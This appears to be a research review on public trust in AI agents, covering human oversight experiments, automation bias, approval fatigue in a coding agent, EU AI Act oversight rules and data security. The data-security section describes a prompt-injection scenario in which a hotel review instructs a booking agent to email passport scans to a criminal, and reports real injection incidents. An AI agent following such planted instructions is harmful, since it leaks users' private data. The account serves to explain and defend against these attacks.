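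People preferred the highest level of human involvement for visas, and for parking permits that officials issue by location under fixed rules. Human involvement affected these preferences much less than cost and accuracy did. For parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had wide discretion, people preferred to limit human involvement to 25%. Human involvement slightly raised respondents' ratings of how fair the visa systems were, but had no detectable effect on fairness ratings for parking permits. The title of the University of Exeter's press release, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, therefore somewhat overstates the findings, though the text mentions that cost and accuracy mattered more.

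This experiment defined human involvement as the share of the decision that an official made. That is not quite the same as oversight, because an official could make none of the initial decisions and still have the power to overturn all of them. The chance to appeal, a separate feature in the experiment, is closer to oversight, and it increased acceptance.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used a vignette experiment to study how people react when they learn that they may not be able to challenge AI. Each of the 1,198 UK participants in their analysis read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work, while others described AI doing it and the benefits of using AI. Some of the AI versions also included a warning, for example that people might be unable to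 contest the AI's decisions fully.

Without a warning, AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. It also strengthened the feeling of losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Adding the warning about contesting decisions raised that feeling to 5.36 and lowered trust in government below its level under human officials.

This is strong evidence that people dislike AI decisions they can't challenge, but weaker evidence that a right to challenge would win their trust, because no participants were told that the government had added a safeguard. Warnings that AI is hard to scrutinise, or that the government would come to depend on it, had almost the same effect (5.43 in both cases), so participants may have been reacting to any bad news about AI. The rise in trust without a warning also needs cautious interpretation, because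 one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just been given a description praising AI's benefits.

Other experiments in public services have had mixed results. Naomi Aoki's online experiment, listed by the University of Tokyo, supports the idea that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust. But *Balancing automation and discretion* reports no significant effects. In that study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing, with decisions made by AI alone, by AI under human supervision, or by a human with AI advice. With only about 14 people in each arrangement, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of around one standard deviation, three times the rise in trust that Wuttke and colleagues measured. In interviews,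 the participants valued human involvement as long as it was more than symbolic.

### Keeping the final say

In all these cases someone else does the overseeing, but an older line of research gives control to the user. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a reaction they called algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), they asked participants to forecast students' test scores using either their own judgement or the forecasts of an imperfect statistical model. Participants chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the rules allowed only small changes. Allowing larger changes added little. The freedom to adjust the forecasts also seems to have improved participants' opinion of the model, since those who had it were more likely to believe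 that the model forecast better than they did.

Later results are more modest. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation as it stood, and others could adjust it. People chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendation increased that preference by seven percentage points, although people then intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations. The seven-point increase is a rough estimate because the sample was small and split between the two versions.

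The importance of having the final say depends heavily on the stakes. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) describe three experiments in which people compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each either advised the participant, who had the final say, or decided automatically. Each also offered better or worse results, with a return of 21% or 3% on an investment, or a dating match with 95% or 75% accuracy. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

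| Experiment | People | Shift towards the algorithm if it left them the final say | Shift if it offered better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | No significant effect | 2.0 points |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |

For the imagined investment, the final say accounted for about 1% to 2% of the variation in people's preferences, and the size of the return for 20% to 25%. With real money the final say made no detectable difference. That result is less decisive than it looks, because losing control of one pound is not much of a loss, and the researchers had planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects. An effect as small as the one in the imagined investment could easily have escaped them. (The three samples add up to 631 people while the abstract gives 841, so a further experiment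 may have dropped out of the published version.)

In the dating experiment, people slightly preferred a human matchmaker when both options gave them equal control. But when only the algorithm gave them the final say, they clearly preferred the algorithm, with an average preference of 5.55. This matters to deployers because adding an employee to review an agent's work doesn't give the customer any more control.

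None of this is direct evidence of trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because people who keep the final say need less trust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, cites a finding that automated investment advice works best when investors remain free to ignore it, because that freedom keeps them engaged. This isn't direct evidence of trust either, for the same reason. Another study in the review found that people paid a fixed wage used an algorithm more when the researchers presented it as "human-augmented". The label alone changed their behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that the public will reward real oversight over nominal oversight.

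### Doctors and recruiters

Some of the clearest support for keeping a professional in charge comes from medicine. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019) that patients resist AI care because they fear it will overlook what is unique about them. The resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human clinician's decision. Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer AI to a human provider if they know the AI is better. Both can be right if patients judge quality by the doctor's presence only when they are told nothing about performance.

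In hiring, however, people may trust the human less than the machine. In a field experiment on recruitment for technology jobs by Avery and colleagues (2024), which Irlenbusch summarises, telling candidates that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men, closing the existing gap. In another study, women were more likely to choose an algorithm over a human evaluator when the human was a man, apparently because they expected the algorithm to be more objective. A promise that "a manager reviews every score" might put such applicants off.

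Applicants don't all react this way. In a 2026 experiment, Irlenbusch and colleagues found that AI involvement in evaluation reduced application rates, especially among women who were less inclined to compete. The two results may differ because the applicants had different ideas about whom the AI was replacing. This could also explain why Horvath and colleagues' respondents wanted less human input when officials had more discretion. In its release, the University of Exeter interprets their answers as a sign of concern about human bias.

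### Why oversight might raise trust

Human oversight might make people trust AI more for at least four reasons. It could give them a sense of control, give them someone to hold responsible, ensure that somebody considers their individual case, or lead them to expect fewer errors. Experiments support some of these reasons much more strongly than others.

The best-supported explanation is a sense of control. It explains why people in the dating experiment chose an algorithm they could overrule, and why Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's forecasters liked being able to make small adjustments nearly as much as large ones. The wish for control isn't specific to AI. Irlenbusch describes experiments in which people delegated too little to both humans and AI, even when either would demonstrably have done better. Evidence of good performance made them rely on AI more but rarely removed the wish to decide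 for themselves. However, Wuttke and colleagues' favourable description of AI raised trust in government even though it made people feel less in control, so efficiency can apparently raise trust by more than the loss of control lowers it.

Two studies are relevant to whether people trust AI more when a named person is responsible for it, though neither tested this. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022), cited by Irlenbusch, participants punished someone less for a bad financial outcome if that person had delegated the task to a machine, but not if they had delegated it to another human. Anyone harmed by an AI decision therefore has reason to want a named person who can't pass the blame to the software. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found that people considered human experts more morally trustworthy than AI but less capable. An overseer might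 therefore reassure people about a system's integrity without improving their view of its ability.

The main evidence for individual attention comes from the medical studies. Irlenbusch also cites an experiment in which people saw it as a real act of kindness when a human decision-maker overrode an algorithm's score in their favour. But the parking permits are a counterexample. One would expect applicants to want a person to listen to their needs and caring responsibilities, yet that is where respondents wanted the least human involvement. An official who gives individual attention also has discretion, which appeals only to people who expect the official to use it well.

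Organisations most readily justify human oversight as a way to correct errors, but this explanation for why people value it has the least experimental support. If people valued human involvement because it catches mistakes, they should value it most when the algorithm makes many. Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement made people more tolerant of inaccurate systems, though it did make them more tolerant of expensive parking permits, perhaps because they accepted that staff cost money. The forecasters' preference is also hard to explain by error correction, since a small adjustment cannot repair a large error. Most of the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study thought the unreviewed email was adequate or good, but still wished they had seen it first.

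People may expect an overseer to catch errors without thinking about accuracy rates in a hypothetical permit system. But Sele and Chugunova warn that putting a human in the loop can increase use of a system while making its decisions less accurate. If people respond mainly to the feeling of control, they could find human oversight reassuring even when it corrects very few errors.

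## Does human oversight catch enough errors to deserve trust?

Human oversight often catches too few errors to deserve much trust, especially when the overseer has to approve one routine action after another. In a 2026 trial, people who worked this way stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Overseers do better when they check a few important decisions and know something about the case that the system doesn't. Knowing that a person oversees an AI agent should therefore not reassure customers much unless they also know what that person can see and do.

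### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms for decades before AI agents existed. Automation bias can make people follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). A parent makes an error of commission by accepting an agent's false statement that the family needs no visas, and an error of omission by not thinking of visas when the agent never mentions them.

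Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated the scan correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

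Warning people about automation bias helps only partly. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid, either alone or in pairs. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid's wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag), probably because a warning to double-check advice doesn't help when the aid gives none. Pairs made as many errors as individuals.

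Attention also fades, even in people who don't particularly trust the machine. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and their performance dropped within half an hour. People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So as an AI agent's errors become rarer, the person overseeing it becomes more likely to miss each one.

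Approval fatigue adds habit to these problems. After dozens of harmless requests for permission, people start to click "approve" without reading.

### Approval requests in a coding agent

The best recent evidence on approval fatigue comes from a trial of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks programmers for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

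Anthropic had an interest in a poor human score because it was announcing an automated check to replace these requests. The testers also had less to lose than most programmers, since they weren't working on their own code. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the automated check also missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

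In ordinary use, programmers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without thinking, but the rate alone can't show that. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught.

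By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. A company could truthfully say that its programmers use an agent with an approval step, even if some of them never see that step.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. After about 750 sessions, users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

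That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some people wanted to take the next step themselves. Users who approve each command can also refuse one without interrupting, so the two groups' interruption rates aren't directly comparable.

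People may also supervise less closely as the work gets harder. Anthropic examined how its business customers' agents used tools and found apparent human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

### Checking an agent's plan

If people read plans more carefully than commands, that may be a reason to have them approve the plan and leave the rest to the agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including changing currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. An agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model, wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers randomly varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct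 each action. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

The currency task shows most clearly how people can miss a flaw in a plan. The task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Unless someone changed the plan, the agent never completed the task correctly. Yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to work. Even among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with the right result, although a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

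Some edits did harm. The agent's original plan for setting an alarm was correct, and it succeeded 95% of the time when left alone. Success fell to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the individual actions. Oversight helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised success from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time on its own and 56% when people were involved in both planning and execution, a difference that could easily be chance. People involved in both also found the work more demanding.

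He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent when it is wrong. Their currency task supports this, but their overall measure overstates how gullible people were. In the credit card task, for example, 79% to 89% of those who saw the original plan trusted it, which the researchers counted as a mistake because the plan was imperfect. But the agent then paid the bill correctly 78% of the time without help, so it was reasonable to expect success. Today's agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users will have fewer errors to find, though Wolfe's results suggest they may miss a larger share of them.

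### Unchecked output at work

Most people who use AI at work have no formal role as overseers, but their employers often rely on them to check what it produces. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. Over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

The 66% figure is the share of people who admit to having done this, not the share of AI output that goes unchecked. Some of them may have skipped a check only when little depended on it. Checking everything also wouldn't prevent every mistake. Melbourne Business School reports that 57% of Australian employees who use AI had relied on it without evaluating its accuracy, while 59% had made mistakes due to AI. Since more employees made mistakes than skipped checks, at least a few must have made mistakes despite always checking.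 A deployer that relies on its staff to check everything should still find out whether they do.

### A thousand requests a day

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on which requests they see. Suppose a travel company's agents make 1,000 approval requests a day, of which 5 are harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster. If each check takes 20 seconds, an employee needs about 5 hours 33 minutes without a break to check them all. If the employee detects 40% of the harmful requests, they catch 2 and miss 3.

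Now suppose the company sends the employee only the 100 riskiest requests, such as large payments to new recipients, and these include 4 of the 5 harmful ones. Checking them takes about 33 minutes. With fewer requests to read and a larger share of them harmful, the employee catches 80% of the 4, or 3.2 a day on average. The employee misses the other 0.8, and the fifth harmful request goes through unchecked, so the total missed is 1.8 a day.

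The table also shows what happens if detection is worse than this.

| What the employee checks | Detection rate | Time per day | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 40% | 5 h 33 min | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The riskiest 100 | 80% | 33 min | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| The riskiest 100 | 40% | 33 min | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| All 1,000 requests | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial | 5 h 33 min | 0.7 | 4.3 |

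Selecting which requests to check catches more harm only if the employee becomes more accurate. If detection stayed at 40%, the company would save 90% of the checking time but miss slightly more harm. It could use the saved time for longer checks, because 5 hours 33 minutes spread over 100 requests allows 200 seconds for each.

The company also has to pick risky requests well. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful requests they see, the selection must include more than 2.5 of the 5 harmful requests on an average day to beat checking everything. A fraudster who learns the selection rules may keep each payment small enough to avoid review. To check what the selection misses, the company could also review 50 random requests from the other 900, which would take about 17 minutes. That sample would include the one harmful request left among the 900 about once in 18 days, so the company would need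 months of results to learn much.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that poor human oversight can be worse than none, even if it catches some harmful requests. He reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a person has the final say.

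Oversight could backfire in this way at the rate found in Anthropic's trial. If an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and people stop 13.6% of them, about 86 go ahead. The approval step might make the company feel safe enough to give the agent more dangerous work. If harmful attempts then rise by more than about 16%, more harm gets through than if there had been no approval step and no extra work.

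Green's other concern is that vendors and agencies can escape responsibility by blaming the person at the end of the process. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had failed to check the match properly, but that doesn't excuse the software's error or the decision to use the software.

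The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had faulted the driver but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the inattention common among people who monitor automation.

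Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Overseers do sometimes catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the researchers reported in 2020 that staff were more likely to overrule a wrong score than a correct one. Unlike a tester with 20 seconds to read a command, these workers had other grounds for their judgement, because they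 had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

Another reply is that better institutions could make up for individual weaknesses. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2023 that oversight should be designed on the assumption that overseers are fallible, including by having them decide collectively and justify their decisions. Skitka and Mosier's pairs are a reason for caution, since adding a second person at the same screen didn't reduce errors. Two people may do better if neither sees the other's answer first.

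Green's first claim is convincing for routine approvals but less so for professionals who have their own information about a case. His claim that oversight rules help flawed systems gain acceptance is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems the same agencies would have rejected without those rules. His remedy can't entirely replace case-by-case oversight, because a well-reviewed system will still get some decisions wrong and someone needs the power to correct them.

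### What the EU's Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under the European Commission's text, the provider must enable overseers to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, and override or stop it.

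When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If this rule had applied in Detroit, the police might have been exempt from it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

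In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will do much to prevent automation bias. It only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and even training did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka and Mosier's experiment. The duty also falls only on the provider, although the bias depends partly on things the deployer controls, such as workload and incentives. A bank that gives a loan officer 200 applications a day can cause automation bias even if the system is well designed. Article 26's requirement for "necessary support" might cover this, depending on how regulators interpret it.

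Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator has to know the right answer to prove that an overseer wrongly followed the machine. If a recruiter accepts an AI system's rejection of a job applicant, nobody will find out how well that applicant would have done. Anthropic avoided this problem in its trial by planting an obviously dangerous command, and regulators could test overseers in a similar way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional methods of compliance testing don't easily cover effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

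An amending law postponed Article 14 six days before it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that it will now apply to uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that month, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. It covers quality management and doesn't establish what counts as effective oversight.

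### When oversight works

Overseers need enough time to examine each case. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts have tight schedules and many cases. A deployer can check whether its own reviewers have enough time by multiplying the number of cases by the time a careful check takes. If the total exceeds the hours its reviewers work, they must be skipping or skimming some cases.

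People who oversee an AI system also need information that doesn't come from it. The Allegheny staff had this, but a parent who reads only the agent's summary of a hotel's refund policy does not. More explanation from the AI is a poor substitute. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations without making the decisions they reached with the AI more accurate. Steps that force people to think, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's, reduced over-reliance but made the system less pleasant to use.

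A reviewer's skill matters mainly relative to the system's. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As agents improve, fewer users will be able to correct their technical work. But users will still know better than any agent that their grandmother can't manage stairs, so they may remain useful for checking whether an action fits what they want.

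Authority means that an overseer can say no without being penalized for it. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour, or demands a written reason for every refusal but none for an approval, has little authority. Holding overseers accountable can help if they are judged on the right things. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This differs from blaming a safety driver after a crash, because the participants knew beforehand what they would answer for and had the means to do it well.

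Finally, a person must still be able to stop or undo the action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of all the agent actions were relatively low-risk, and nearly half were software engineering, so the share may be higher for agents that make payments. A reviewer can check a reversible action the next day, with time to think, and a missed error does less harm. Companies can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by holding a booking for 24 hours before the agent pays.

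## How much does data security matter to trust?

Data security matters to trust in AI agents, but people change their behaviour less than their stated worries suggest. In a large international survey about governments' use of AI, people had less confidence in the protection of personal information than in any other outcome. Yet among people who already use AI, worry about privacy barely improved predictions of how much of a task they would hand over. Experiments suggest that people trust an agent more when it can't see what they want to keep private. But most customers stay with a company after a data breach.

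### What an agent can give away

The parent's booking agent can open the mailbox, pay with the saved card, use the airline account and write to strangers. Anyone who gains control of the agent can do all of this without stealing a password. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love an assistant that orders things and pays bills, but doesn't trust any agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records.

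One way to gain control of an agent is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text it reads. Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart, so a well-built database treats whatever a customer types in the "name" box as a name. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such boundary. The model receives the user's request and any web pages or emails as a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so a sentence hidden in a web page can have the same effect as an order from the user.

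Suppose the parent asks the agent to find a hotel and email the details to the grandparents. An attack might go like this:

1. A criminal posts a hotel review containing a note to visiting AI agents, which claims that the hotel needs guests' passports before it can confirm a price.
2. The agent reads the review while it compares hotels.
3. It takes the note for part of its job and finds the passport scans in the mailbox.
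4. It emails the scans to the address in the review, then books the hotel.

The parent gets the right hotel at the right price and may never learn about the email.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content that a stranger could have written, and a way to send information out. This theft fails if any one of them is missing. Without the mailbox the agent has no passports to find, without the review it never reads the criminal's note, and without an outward channel it can't send the scans. An agent with only two of the three can still do other damage, such as booking the wrong hotel. But booking a holiday seems to need all three. Email alone can provide them, since a mailbox holds private letters, accepts messages from anyone and sends replies. An agent can also leak data without sending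 an email, because even loading an image from a web address can carry data to whoever owns that address.

Filters that look for hidden instructions reduce the risk. Willison complains that vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep rewording their attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said much the same.

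It is much less clear how often criminals succeed. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) stated that the company had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale. More recent reports are less reassuring. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. But neither development shows how many ordinary users have lost anything.

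### Hackers, or the company itself

People who worry about their data may be worried about thieves or about the company they gave it to. Two-thirds of EY's respondents worried about hacking, and half of SEON's were uncomfortable letting an agent use their card. But the most popular condition for trusting AI in the Melbourne survey was a right to opt out of the system using one's data, which protects people against the organisation that holds it.

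An organisation can do great harm with data even when nobody has stolen it, as the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands shows. The government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, using an algorithm that disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or a migrant background, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large seller of computing services, sent AI agents prompts designed to collect data from the computers the agents ran on. The company did this as part of its measures against abuse and says it will stop. Most security advice associates this technique with criminals, but here a legitimate business used it.

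The other incident comes from a newsletter summary, so it deserves some caution. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dragos planted traceable web addresses and login credentials in about two million prompts to popular AI services. Outsiders later used these addresses and credentials. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of intermediary companies reading customers' prompts without permission. A user whose password leaked this way could not tell which had happened.

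### What people expect of governments

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked about data protection in its 2025 trust survey. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 their confidence that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI in future. The OECD counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

| Outcome when government agencies use AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
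| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information from unauthorised access or misuse | 32% |

Each country counts equally in these averages. More people expect AI to make government cheaper and more helpful than expect it to be fair, open or careful with their data. Data protection comes last at 32%, but only by two points. Up to a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so not all of the other 68% expect a leak.

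The wording covers both distrust of officials and distrust of their computers, so someone who trusts officials but thinks their computers are badly out of date would give the same low rating as someone who distrusts only the officials.

The OECD examined how much data protection matters to people's overall view, which low confidence in data protection doesn't show. It counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about and used a regression to see which beliefs and characteristics went with a higher count. The percentages in the table add up to 223, so people were confident about 2.23 outcomes on average.

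| Belief or characteristic | Extra outcomes the person was confident about |
|---|---|
| Expects the government to regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, compared with not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Expects the government to balance the interests of different generations | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Expects the government to cooperate with business, unions and others on long-term issues | 0.38 |
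| Aged 18 to 29, compared with 50 or older | 0.35 |
| Expects agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Man, compared with woman | 0.21 |

Confidence in regulation had three times the weight of confidence in data handling, which the OECD calls a "small but effective lever" for improving attitudes. The numbers are consistent with a small effect, but a single survey can't show that the lever is effective, because nobody improved data handling and then measured whether attitudes improved.

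Optimism about AI was also more strongly associated with confidence in the government's ability to cut greenhouse gas emissions than with confidence in data handling. Cutting emissions has almost nothing to do with AI, so the regression probably reflects a general view of whether the government can manage difficult things. The OECD suggests something similar.

I would not read the 0.25 as the weight of data *security*, for three reasons.

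The belief included in the regression is that agencies use personal data legitimately, and the question behind it doesn't mention hackers or AI. The question on regulation gives AI as its example, which brings it closer to what the OECD was trying to predict. The model also includes trust in the government and the civil service. People who trust the state with their data tend to trust it in other ways too, and the regression's estimate for data handling reflects only what the other answers don't already explain.

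In the survey, 52% of people thought agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes, while 32% thought agencies using AI would protect it. The gap may arise because AI itself makes people more nervous. It could equally arise because the second question also covered unauthorised access, and some people trust agencies' intentions but doubt their security.

A reputation for handling data well evidently doesn't produce trust in AI by itself. In Finland, 79% of people expected government agencies to use their data legitimately, far above the average, yet Finland had the lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey. The two surveys asked about different things, though, since the Melbourne one was not about government.

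### Worry that doesn't predict delegation

In their survey of 289 Americans who had used AI, Wheeler and colleagues found even less evidence that privacy mattered. Concern about data sharing and profiling averaged 2.85 out of 5 and was highest for mental health and personal finance (3.32 each) and lowest for learning (2.34). After the researchers accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors, each extra point of privacy concern was associated with a change of only 0.003 in how much of the task people wanted to delegate, on a scale from 0 to 4.

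The number of respondents is not the main problem. The plausible range for that figure runs from −0.036 to 0.043. Even at the lower end, moving from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" would reduce delegation by only about 0.14 points, less than a third of the effect of a single point of trust. (A second version of the model, with fewer controls, leaves room for a somewhat larger effect but also found no clear link.)

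A bigger limitation is that all the respondents had used AI. People so worried about privacy that they had never used it could not take part. The worry has affected these people most, so the results may understate its effect.

The model also compared people within each area of life, so differences between areas counted as effects of the area rather than of privacy concern. Mental health had the joint highest privacy concern and the least delegation, while learning had the lowest concern and plenty of delegation. Privacy could explain that contrast, but there are other reasons not to hand a therapy journal to software, so it doesn't prove that privacy matters either.

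Alternatively, concern about privacy may reduce delegation by lowering trust. Suppose, hypothetically, that each extra point of concern lowers trust in the agent by 0.3 points. In this survey, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, so each point of concern would be associated with 0.3 × 0.47, or 0.14 points, less. A model that already includes trust would attribute all of that difference to trust and show no separate effect of privacy concern. Wheeler and colleagues did not test this, but they cite research on smart-home devices in which perceived security risk discouraged people indirectly, by changing their attitudes and their sense of control. The Melbourne model is a reason for doubt, because it found little connection between perceived risk and trust, but its measure of risk combined hacking with job losses and misinformation.

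Many researchers would start with the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they care about privacy and then give their data away. For example, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents consider chatbot conversations sensitive, although many users put sensitive details into them. In a 2017 experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, MIT students, including some who had said they cared about privacy, gave up their friends' email addresses in return for pizza.

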